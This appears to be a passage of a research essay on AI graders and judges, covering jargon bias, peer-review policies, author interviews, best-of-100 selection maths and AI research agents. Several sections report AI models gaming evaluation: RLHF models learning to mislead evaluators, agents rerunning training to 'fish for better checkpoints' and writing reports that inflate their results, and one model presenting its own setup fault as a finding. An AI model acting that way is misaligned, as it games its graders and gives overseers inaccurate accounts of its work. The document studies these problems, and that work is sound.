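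Estimating β requires answers that vary in style. If A always used exactly four more technical terms than B, their comparisons alone could not separate a bonus for jargon from a real difference in quality. Even with varied answers, β measures only how strongly jargon is associated with winning, so it cannot show how much of the bonus is undeserved. In Cao and colleagues' data, the more technical answer usually won, perhaps because it often contained more expertise. If so, the adjustment would take away credit that a chatbot had earned.

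Some of these errors are tolerable in a ranking of chatbots, which averages over many answers, but not in a verdict on one paper. The formula deducts the same amount from any two papers with six technical terms per 100 words, even if one needs every term and the other needs none. Measuring more features would not help much, because whether a paper needs a term depends on its argument. A reward model retrained on matched pairs may have the same weakness if it has only learned to penalize jargon.

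### Changing the instructions and the criteria

Telling a judge to ignore style is easy but has not worked well so far. The graders in Jadhav and colleagues' study marked down informal essays despite being told not to penalise style, and stricter prompts for AI reviewers have mostly lowered scores without improving the ranking of papers.

Setting the criteria before the judge sees any answers has shown more promise. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave 13 language models 650 questions with six answers each. For each question, every model compared all 15 pairs of answers in both orders. They counted how often a model's verdict depended on the order, and how many verdicts would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking.

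The most consistent model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, contradicted itself on 7% of pairs when the six answers came from models of very different ability, and on 25% when one model had written all six. A conference's borderline papers are more like the second case, and a small bonus for style could decide the result.

Feng and colleagues suspected that the judges were changing their criteria from pair to pair, so they had a judge write its criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair. This reduced contradictions by 16.1% and violations of a single ranking by 11.0%. These are relative reductions, so a judge that contradicted itself on 40% of pairs would still do so on about 34%.

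A judge that always chose the answer with more jargon would be consistent, but not necessarily correct. Across the 13 models, the less consistent ones made more errors on pairs with a labelled winner (a rank correlation of about 0.88), so consistency is a useful guide when choosing a judge. But this correlation does not show that fixing the criteria removed any errors. The judge also wrote the criteria itself and could have included "uses precise terminology". A person who had to approve the list first could remove that criterion.

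In the same study, combining the verdicts of three different models made judging slightly more consistent. Having copies of one model debate the answers usually made judging less consistent, and in one case more than doubled the rate of contradictions.

Scoring each quality separately should stop polish from raising a paper's mark for soundness. Wu and Aji found that this helped language models notice factual errors. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) also argue against relying on one overall score when judging reviews, because AI-written reviews could earn high overall scores even when their criticisms were generic and unevenly supported by the paper.

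But a judge's separate scores can all reflect the same general impression. When L. Li and colleagues changed only a paper's abstract, its soundness score rose along with the others. A conference could try withholding the abstract and introduction from the model that scores soundness, though none of these studies tested that.

### Checking the substance

Better criteria help little if a model does not follow a paper's argument. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 sources, describes a test by Dycke and Gurevych of whether automated reviewers do. In 133 accepted papers on AI and language processing, they made 391 edits that broke the support for a scientific claim and 540 that left the science intact. The automated reviewers' scores did not differ significantly between the two kinds of edit.

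Running the code avoids this problem because it tests the result instead of the description. If a paper reports 91% accuracy and its code produces 84%, a grader who runs the code will see the difference, however confident the paper's wording is. In the study of AI-run research, auditors were also much more accurate when they had access to records of the work.

People still seem to matter for this work. Wang and colleagues cite a randomised study in which 103 teams assessed whether research could be reproduced. Teams of people scored 94%, people with AI help 91%, and teams led by AI about 37%. The teams without AI also found more coding errors. AI agents have improved quickly, so the 37% figure may already be out of date.

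Code that runs correctly can still analyse invented data, and an author who fabricates results can fabricate logs too. Some experiments also cost too much for a journal to repeat. Reviewers can check that the published numbers follow from the saved outputs, but they still have to trust that the outputs came from a real experiment.

Checking references takes less work. 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AI-written submissions, cites a Columbia University study that found the share of biomedical papers with at least one invented reference rose from about 4 in 10,000 in 2023 to about 57 in 10,000 in early 2026. At ICLR 2026, the programme chairs checked every flagged reference themselves, and at least three people looked at each affected paper. ICLR then rejected all papers confirmed to contain invented references and let authors appeal.

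This catches sources that do not exist, but a reviewer has to read a real source to find out whether it supports the sentence that cites it. Even AI reviewers with search tools missed around half of the citation errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted.

For mathematics, the strongest safeguard is a proof checked by computer in a language such as Lean, but the theorem it proves may differ from the paper's claim. For example, a paper might claim that its training method always finds the best solution, when the formal theorem covers only convex problems, which have no misleading local optima. If the paper's experiments use neural networks, the theorem doesn't apply to them, because training a neural network is not a convex problem.

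Contradictory assumptions are worse, because they let the computer accept any conclusion. If a theorem applies only to numbers that are both above 1 and below 1, no such number exists to be a counterexample. Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the paper's claim. This is usually much less work than checking the proof by hand, but it requires a person or model that understands both.

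All these checks are better at catching false claims than true ones that add nothing to the paper. Even a certificate from Lean could become a formal trapping if the paper would lose nothing without the theorem, so the reviewer still has to ask what the theorem contributes.

### Questioning the authors

An editor can put that question to the paper's authors. In August 2026, Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University tried this at *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), where he is an editor-in-chief. According to 机器之心, he informally picked ten papers that the journal was about to reject without review and invited their authors to talk.

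One author withdrew the paper, one was too busy, and one booked a meeting but did not attend. Shah asked the other seven authors basic questions about their problem, symbols and claimed results, then more detailed ones about their technical choices.

| How the author did | Papers |
|---|---|
| Answered every question | 1 |
| Explained the main idea but struggled with technical details | 3 |
| Could not answer basic questions | 3 |

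The three authors who could not answer basic questions had each written their paper alone. One of them could not find where the main text supported several key results from the abstract. Two authors who failed at this stage later sent written answers, which Pangram's detector classified as entirely AI-written.

All ten papers were rejected, including the one whose author had answered everything. That author understood the paper well but had made a serious error in one of its main results, which Shah found. The author acknowledged the error, and TMLR allowed a corrected version.

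The sample is small, and Shah chose only from papers that the journal already planned to reject, so the trial cannot show how common such authors are among submissions in general. He also did not test whether an AI reviewer would have rated these papers highly, so the trial is not direct evidence about formal trappings. But it shows that an interview can reveal things that a finished manuscript does not. The trial took 20 to 25 hours for eight papers, or roughly three hours each.

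Shah and three colleagues have built an automated version. *greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of it on 31 researchers. A language model wrote eight questions about each paper. Some asked for the reason behind a choice the paper did not explain, and others asked under what conditions the method would fail. Each researcher took a 15-minute test on one of their own papers and another on an unfamiliar paper they had received the day before.

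Researchers scored an average of 49.7 out of 100 on tests about their own papers and 27.2 on tests about unfamiliar ones. If you picked one test of each kind at random, the one on the researcher's own paper would have the higher score about 90% of the time. That figure rose to 93% without the multiple-choice questions, whose answers people could find by searching the PDF.

These results are promising, but Payan and colleagues put the best false-positive rate at around 20%. At that rate, a journal that tested 1,000 authors who understood their papers would wrongly flag about 200. Much of the trouble came from the automatic grading, which participants found rigid. One researcher lost marks for an answer about something they had invented. Others faced questions about parts of the work that a co-author had done.

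Preparation also gave mixed results. One participant had an AI explain the unfamiliar paper beforehand and scored 1.3, compared with 51 on their own paper. Another, who knew the field, prepared for five minutes and scored 50.6, almost as high as on their own paper. The participants did not know the purpose of the test, whereas an author who wanted to pass off an AI-written paper would know it and have weeks to study.

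The system also uses an AI grader to mark written answers, and the researchers did not test whether jargon or confidence raised those marks. If either did, that would be a weakness in a test meant to catch authors who hide behind polished text.

In *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026), TMLR's editors announced that from January 2027 they would require some authors to take a greCAPTCHA interview before full review. greCAPTCHA's developers advise against treating a low score as proof of misconduct, and participants often asked for a human to oversee decisions and hear appeals.

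### What conferences and journals allow

Journals can also make unnecessary jargon count against a paper. In August 2026, TMLR changed its acceptance criteria to put more emphasis on clear writing. 机器之心 reports that this was partly because its editors found current AI writing roundabout and overloaded with jargon. Reiter (2026) describes a blunter rule in *desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity*, where an editor rejects a paper they cannot understand after 10 to 15 minutes.

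Such rules take away the advantage of sounding difficult, as long as a person applies them, because AI reviewers tend to devote less of their criticism to clarity than human reviewers do. An editor from outside the field may mistake necessary terms for bad writing, and the rules may hurt authors working in a second language most.

Rules on AI reviewing vary more. In May 2026, Fichtl and colleagues examined the policies of 63 leading conferences in AI and related fields and 48 leading medical journals.

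| Policy on AI use by reviewers | AI conferences | Medical journals |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 13 (21%) | 28 (58%) |
| Partly allowed | 32 (51%) | 18 (38%) |
| Venue runs its own AI-assisted reviewing | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) |
| No policy | 17 (27%) | 1 (2%) |

The conferences that allow reviewers some use of AI mostly permit help with language. The medical journals are more concerned with confidentiality, and 15 of the 18 with partial rules forbid reviewers from uploading the manuscript.

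**A ban** on reviewers using language models is hard to enforce. ICML 2026 hid text in submissions and caught 506 reviewers using language models after agreeing not to. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 submissions because the author assigned to review other papers in return had broken the rule. People checked every flagged review. The method catches reviewers who give the whole paper to a chatbot, but not those who describe it in their own words and ask for an opinion.

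Kim and colleagues compared reviewers whom ICML had randomly assigned to either a ban on AI use or a policy allowing limited help. The choice of policy had almost no effect on paper scores, final decisions or reviewers' confidence, though reviews were 5.5 to 7% longer under the permissive policy. This is good evidence that allowing limited help does not change outcomes much. It is weaker evidence about reviews written entirely by AI, because some reviewers under the ban used a model anyway and most use under the permissive policy was modest.

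**AI assistance** can also focus on the review instead of the paper. Wang and colleagues report that an AI tool at ICLR 2025 offered suggestions on 18,946 draft reviews, and that reviewers revised 5,031 of those reviews. Readers judged the revised reviews clearer and more informative. The tool did not change scores or take part in decisions, so any bias toward equations in its suggestions would have had little chance to affect the result. ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Reviewer Guidelines* list a similar tool, REVAS, under checks for common problems in reviews. *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process* (Cox, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at a human–computer interaction conference that also keeps people responsible for the outcome.

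**A labelled AI review** goes further, because editors and authors can read the model's opinion of the paper. AAAI-26 added one to every submission. TMLR began testing the same approach in July 2026, with a review that covers only soundness and makes no recommendation. The 2027 *Call for Papers* for AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, schedules the release of an AI review alongside the human ones. The label lets an editor discount the review, but reading that a paper is "rigorous" may still sway them.

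**Counting AI scores towards acceptance** would give the model's preferences the most influence. Fichtl and colleagues' results on 50 ICLR 2026 submissions suggest that much would depend on the choice of model. People gave the papers an average score of 4.3, GPT-5 gave 6.8, and two open models gave 7.9. GPT-5's scores correlated moderately well with the human ones (0.62), but Llama 4 Scout's showed almost no correlation (−0.01), so changing the pass mark could not make them informative.

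AI judgements may already affect acceptance unofficially. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of ICLR 2024 in which papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted than similar papers without one, and 4.9 points more likely if they were borderline. These figures are estimates because the analysts had to infer AI use from the text.

Supporters of wider AI use in peer review point to the weakness of human review. In *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*, Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues cite an average agreement between reviewers of only 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They argue for supervised trials that compare AI on specific tasks with how peer review actually performs. That standard is fair, but the trials should include papers written to get a good review from the model.

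Conferences are also changing their rules for authors, in different directions. NeurIPS requires people to write substantially all of the text in its 2026 position papers. The FAccT conference on fairness and accountability banned generated text in 2026 but will allow it in 2027 if authors disclose it and take full responsibility for it (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*). Editors can learn from a disclosure who or what wrote an equation, but not whether the paper needs it.

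### The arms-race argument

Every remedy also changes authors' incentives. Wang and colleagues argue that AI has made papers easier to produce, which increases submissions and pushes conferences to automate reviewing. An automated reviewer behaves predictably, so authors can learn what it rewards. When conferences respond with new checks, authors adapt again.

The incentive is easy to see in a small calculation. Suppose an author would give 200 hours of work for an acceptance, and another round of polishing raises the chance of acceptance by one percentage point. That round is worth

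0.01 × 200 = 2 hours

Another rewrite isn't worth an author's time if it takes a day by hand, but it is if a language model can do it in ten minutes, even if the paper is no better.

Polished writing used to take more effort and often came with careful work, so editors could treat it as some evidence of quality. It is weaker evidence now that polish takes little effort. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of ICLR in which annual growth in submissions rose from 25% before ChatGPT to 59% afterwards, while acceptance became a weaker predictor of later citations. The analysis suggests that easy polish and overstretched reviewers both contributed, though other changes in the field could have too.

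TMLR has tried to slow the cycle by limiting submissions, which had tripled in a year, while single-author papers had increased thirteenfold. Since July 2026, authors who write only single-author papers may submit two a year, or four if they also review actively. The quota reduces attempts but gives authors even more reason to polish each paper.

There is reason to prefer checks that are easier to pass by doing the work than by faking it. An author can rewrite jargon in minutes if a grader deducts points for it, but if a reviewer reruns the analysis, the easiest way to pass may be to have a sound one. Feedback can also lead authors to do real work. ICLR reports that 31% of responding ICML authors with experimental results ran new experiments after using Google's pre-submission tool. Satisfied authors may have been more likely to respond to the survey, but a new experiment is a real improvement.

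The later stages of the arms race remain mostly a prediction. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have shown how authors could evade many defences, but have rarely studied how authors at a real conference respond to a new rule and how the conference then changes its rules. They also warn that defences may harm the wrong people. A determined author can rewrite a paper until it passes a detector, while an honest author writing in a second language may have to appeal against a false accusation.

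## What it means when AI judges the work of other AIs

When an AI grader marks one essay, a small bias affects one student. But developers also use graders to pick the best of many machine-written texts, then train new models on those picks. When this selection is repeated, a slight preference for formal trappings can become the main difference between the texts that are picked and those that are rejected.

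### Picking the best of a hundred

Suppose a grader scores each text by

score = q + b·t

where q is the text's quality, t is its amount of formal trappings and b is the bonus for each unit of trappings. Let b be 0.5. Quality and trappings vary independently, each along a bell curve centred on zero, and quality has a standard deviation of 1. A model writes 100 texts and the grader keeps the one with the highest score.

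On a bell curve, the best of 100 values lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. If trappings have a standard deviation of s, the winning text will on average have

q = 2.51 / √(1 + b²s²)
t = 2.51 × bs² / √(1 + b²s²)

| Case | Winner's quality | Winner's trappings |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus for trappings | 2.51 | 0 |
| Bonus of 0.5, s = 1 | 2.24 | 1.12 |
| Bonus of 0.5, s = 2 | 1.77 | 3.55 |
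| Bonus of 0.5, s = 4 | 1.12 | 8.97 |

When trappings vary as much as quality does, the bonus lowers the quality of the winning text by about a tenth, compared with the text an unbiased grader would have picked. When trappings vary four times as much, the bonus lowers it by more than half, even though the grader is no more biased than before. Trappings then account for four-fifths of the variation in scores, so they mostly decide which text wins.

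Such a wide spread is plausible because a language model can vary the trappings of a text much more easily than the quality of its argument.

If trappings do no harm, even the winner in the last row is better than a text picked at random, which has an average quality of zero. But that winner has eight units of trappings for each point of quality, so if each unit of trappings makes the text worse for readers by more than an eighth of a point, they would be better off with a random text.

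A bonus of 0.5 may also be too high. In the experiment that varied six features of 120 papers, formal technical wording raised scores by only about a tenth of a point out of ten compared with plain wording. With b at 0.1, the winner's quality is 2.33 even if trappings vary four times as much as quality. A real grader might stop giving extra credit once a text becomes absurdly technical, which would limit the damage.

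The assumption that quality and trappings are independent matters even more. If better texts tend to be more technical, with a correlation of 0.5, the winner's quality in the last row rises from 1.12 to 1.90. If worse texts tend to be more technical, with a correlation of −0.5, the winner's quality falls to zero, no better than choosing at random. The correlation can also fall once writers learn what the grader rewards, because those with weak results have the most to gain from adding trappings.

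### Training on a grader's scores

Training works like repeated selection, so a preference that an AI grader picked up from its own training data can grow stronger in the models trained on its scores.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training a model on a reward model's scores. It found that models learned to persuade human evaluators even when their answers were wrong.

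The researchers then replaced the imperfect reward with a perfect one, rewarding a question-answering model only for correct answers and a programming model only when its programs passed every test. Correctness improved, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. The question-answering reward did not improve the model's explanations, which evaluators generally found unconvincing, so they tended to say they were unsure. A grader that rewards convincing explanations could therefore rank a more accurate model below a less accurate one.

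This supports the idea that the reward, rather than training in general, made the models misleading. But the models are now old, the evaluators were people, and the experiment did not isolate technical language. A more direct test would train two copies of a current model, one on an LLM judge's scores and the other on known correct answers, then compare how their jargon, confidence and accuracy changed.

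Some users suspect that current models already write for AI graders. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. This is a commentator's impression, and it could equally describe a model that optimizes for test scores or one that writes in an impressive style.

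### When a model judges its own work

A developer may use the same model to write candidate texts and to choose between them. If the model gives higher scores to text in its own style, all of its candidates share that advantage over any human text in the comparison.

A study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, reported in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), found that greater capability did not reduce a model's tendency to favour its own output and could make it worse. This preference is hard to interpret by itself, because a more capable model's output may really be better.

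The research group Epoch AI had a better baseline because its staff judged the work by hand. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In the research tasks, the models also preferred their own output to better human work. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against the staff's standard, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

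If the staff judged the human work correctly, the models' preference was a mistake, but style may not have caused it. A model that overlooks a flaw while writing will probably overlook it again while judging. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by rewriting both texts in the same style. If the model still preferred its own text, overlooked flaws would be the more likely cause.

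Human work can be both better and plainer than AI work, as an earlier round of the same project illustrates. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares two charts made for the same assignment. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to follow but produced a chart cluttered with too much information, while a human designer made a simple one.

Models do not favour their own work in every setting. After controlling for experts' marks, Gonzalez and colleagues found that LLM judges barely favoured proofs from their own model family. A proof gives a judge something definite to check, while choosing between two research plans depends much more on taste.

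### Judging research proposals

AI systems that do research need to choose ideas before they have results. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a test of this ability from 1,099 real research proposals. They warn that without a reliable filter, such systems may scale up flawed methods.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could act as that filter for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. The researchers worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

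The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart and was strongly confident about after discussion. Other researchers' scores supported that person's choice an estimated 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, made the same choice 60% of the time.

Some of that 60% may be luck. If a model guessed on 92 independent pairs, its accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 5.2 percentage points. The best of 19 such models would be expected to score

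50 + 1.84 × 5.2 ≈ 60%

The 19 models averaged only about 52% accuracy. However, Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it spent more effort on reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. Those increases suggest it had some real ability, though the number of pairs is small.

Newer models did not clearly do better. Claude Haiku 4.5, the oldest of the 19, scored 56%, and Claude Opus 5, the most recent, scored 51%.

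Baig and colleagues studied causes of these results other than jargon, including the order of the proposals. Reversing the order changed some models' stated probability of preferring a proposal by up to 25 percentage points on average, and models that were more sensitive to order tended to be less accurate.

The other main cause was the question behind each proposal. The instructions told both people and models not to dwell on how well a proposal answered its question. But when two proposals answered the same question, models based 42% of their written justifications mainly on how well the proposals answered it. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on these pairs by an average of 17 points.

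With the question visible, Fable 5 was right on 69% of pairs that answered different questions but only 31% of pairs that answered the same question. The exact 31% figure is uncertain because there were only 18 same-question pairs. But that figure is more relevant to picking the best of many candidates, because they usually answer the same question.

The models also seemed to have useful information that their choices did not reflect. Baig and colleagues asked five of them which proposal in each pair was more novel. These ratings correlated with the researchers' preferences at 0.36 to 0.51, but with the models' own choices at between −0.22 and 0.12.

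Since one model wrote all the proposals with the same set of instructions, they probably varied less in style than proposals from many authors would. The results are still relevant to formal trappings, because a grader that detects little of a proposal's quality leaves more room for style to affect its choices. If scores and quality both follow bell curves, a grader's accuracy on pairs is related to the correlation r between them by

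accuracy = ½ + arcsin(r) / π

The model's accuracy of 60% corresponds to a correlation of 0.31 with true quality, and people's accuracy of 77% to a correlation of 0.75. If each picked the best of 100 proposals, the expected quality of the pick would be about 0.78 standard deviations above the mean for the model and 1.88 for people, compared with 2.51 for a perfect grader. These figures are optimistic for both because the benchmark mostly excludes close calls. They also treat the researchers' confident preferences as the truth.

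Before the filtering, the researchers agreed with one another on only 53% of pairs, close to chance. In 17% of their disagreements, the main problem was that one of them had misread the proposal, and in another 6% both had found the text confusing. A reader of *TASTE* objected on the forum LessWrong that people had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and that the models used little reasoning and had no web search.

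A small trial by the same team also shows how uncertain human selection can be. In December 2025 they used AI to generate 40 safety proposals, picked the two they liked most and entered them among 74 proposals for a research fellowship. One ranked 37th and the other last. Nobody running the selection noticed that an AI had written them.

### Research with a measurable outcome

Graders matter much less when an experiment can show which idea works. In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic described AI agents that looked for ways to reduce ten measurable faults, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. Each agent worked on one fault: it searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, measured the change on safety benchmarks, and then tried to improve the method. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced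 researchers.

An agent could not succeed here by describing a poor method in impressive language, since the method still had to change the trained model's behaviour. But if a benchmark uses an LLM judge to score the trained model's answers, a method might score well by making those answers sound more careful.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) also tested research ability by results. In eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model designed a series of experiments and drew conclusions from the results, while a separate coding agent wrote the code. Sherburn measured how much compute the model needed to match the best human attempt at each task. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the human experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

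This contrasts sharply with the near-chance results in *TASTE*, but the two tests measure different abilities. In Sherburn's tasks, a model that chose a poor experiment could see the result and try something else. In *TASTE*, a model had only the text of each proposal, and its answer counted as correct if it matched a person's preference. The earlier test also did not include Opus 5.5.

A measured outcome can still mislead if an agent reports only its lucky runs. In Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training technique. They compared the results with a recent human invention that the models had not seen. After they adjusted for training speed and excluded improvements that broke the task's rules, Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human method's gains and Fable 5's achieved none.

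Both models had reported better results after repeating almost identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a high score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If ten identical runs differ only by luck, the best will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the true result. Luck then has the same effect as trappings in the selection example, because it makes the winner look better than it is. Rerunning the chosen version would expose the problem, since its luck would probably not last.

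The written reports also made the work look more impressive. Both described in detail mechanisms that did little, and barely mentioned the earlier research behind them. Owen and Bye note that the reports were not directly untrue. Such technical detail is close to a formal trapping, and a grader who saw only the report would have had little reason to doubt it. The researchers found the problems by checking the experiments and the models' records of their reasoning.

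An AI can measure something accurately and still misinterpret the result. In the earlier round of Epoch's work tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment but allowed the models it was testing too little text for their answers, so 22% of runs returned no answer. Hong and colleagues report that Astra presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities instead of a fault in its set-up.

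People also have to decide what is worth measuring. frmsaul (2026) argues in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that developers can delegate safety tasks scored by an easily checked number, even to AI systems they don't fully trust. But some questions, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models, are hard to turn into a number. If developers let an AI grader choose the questions, it will often have to compare written proposals before any experiment can show which one was better.
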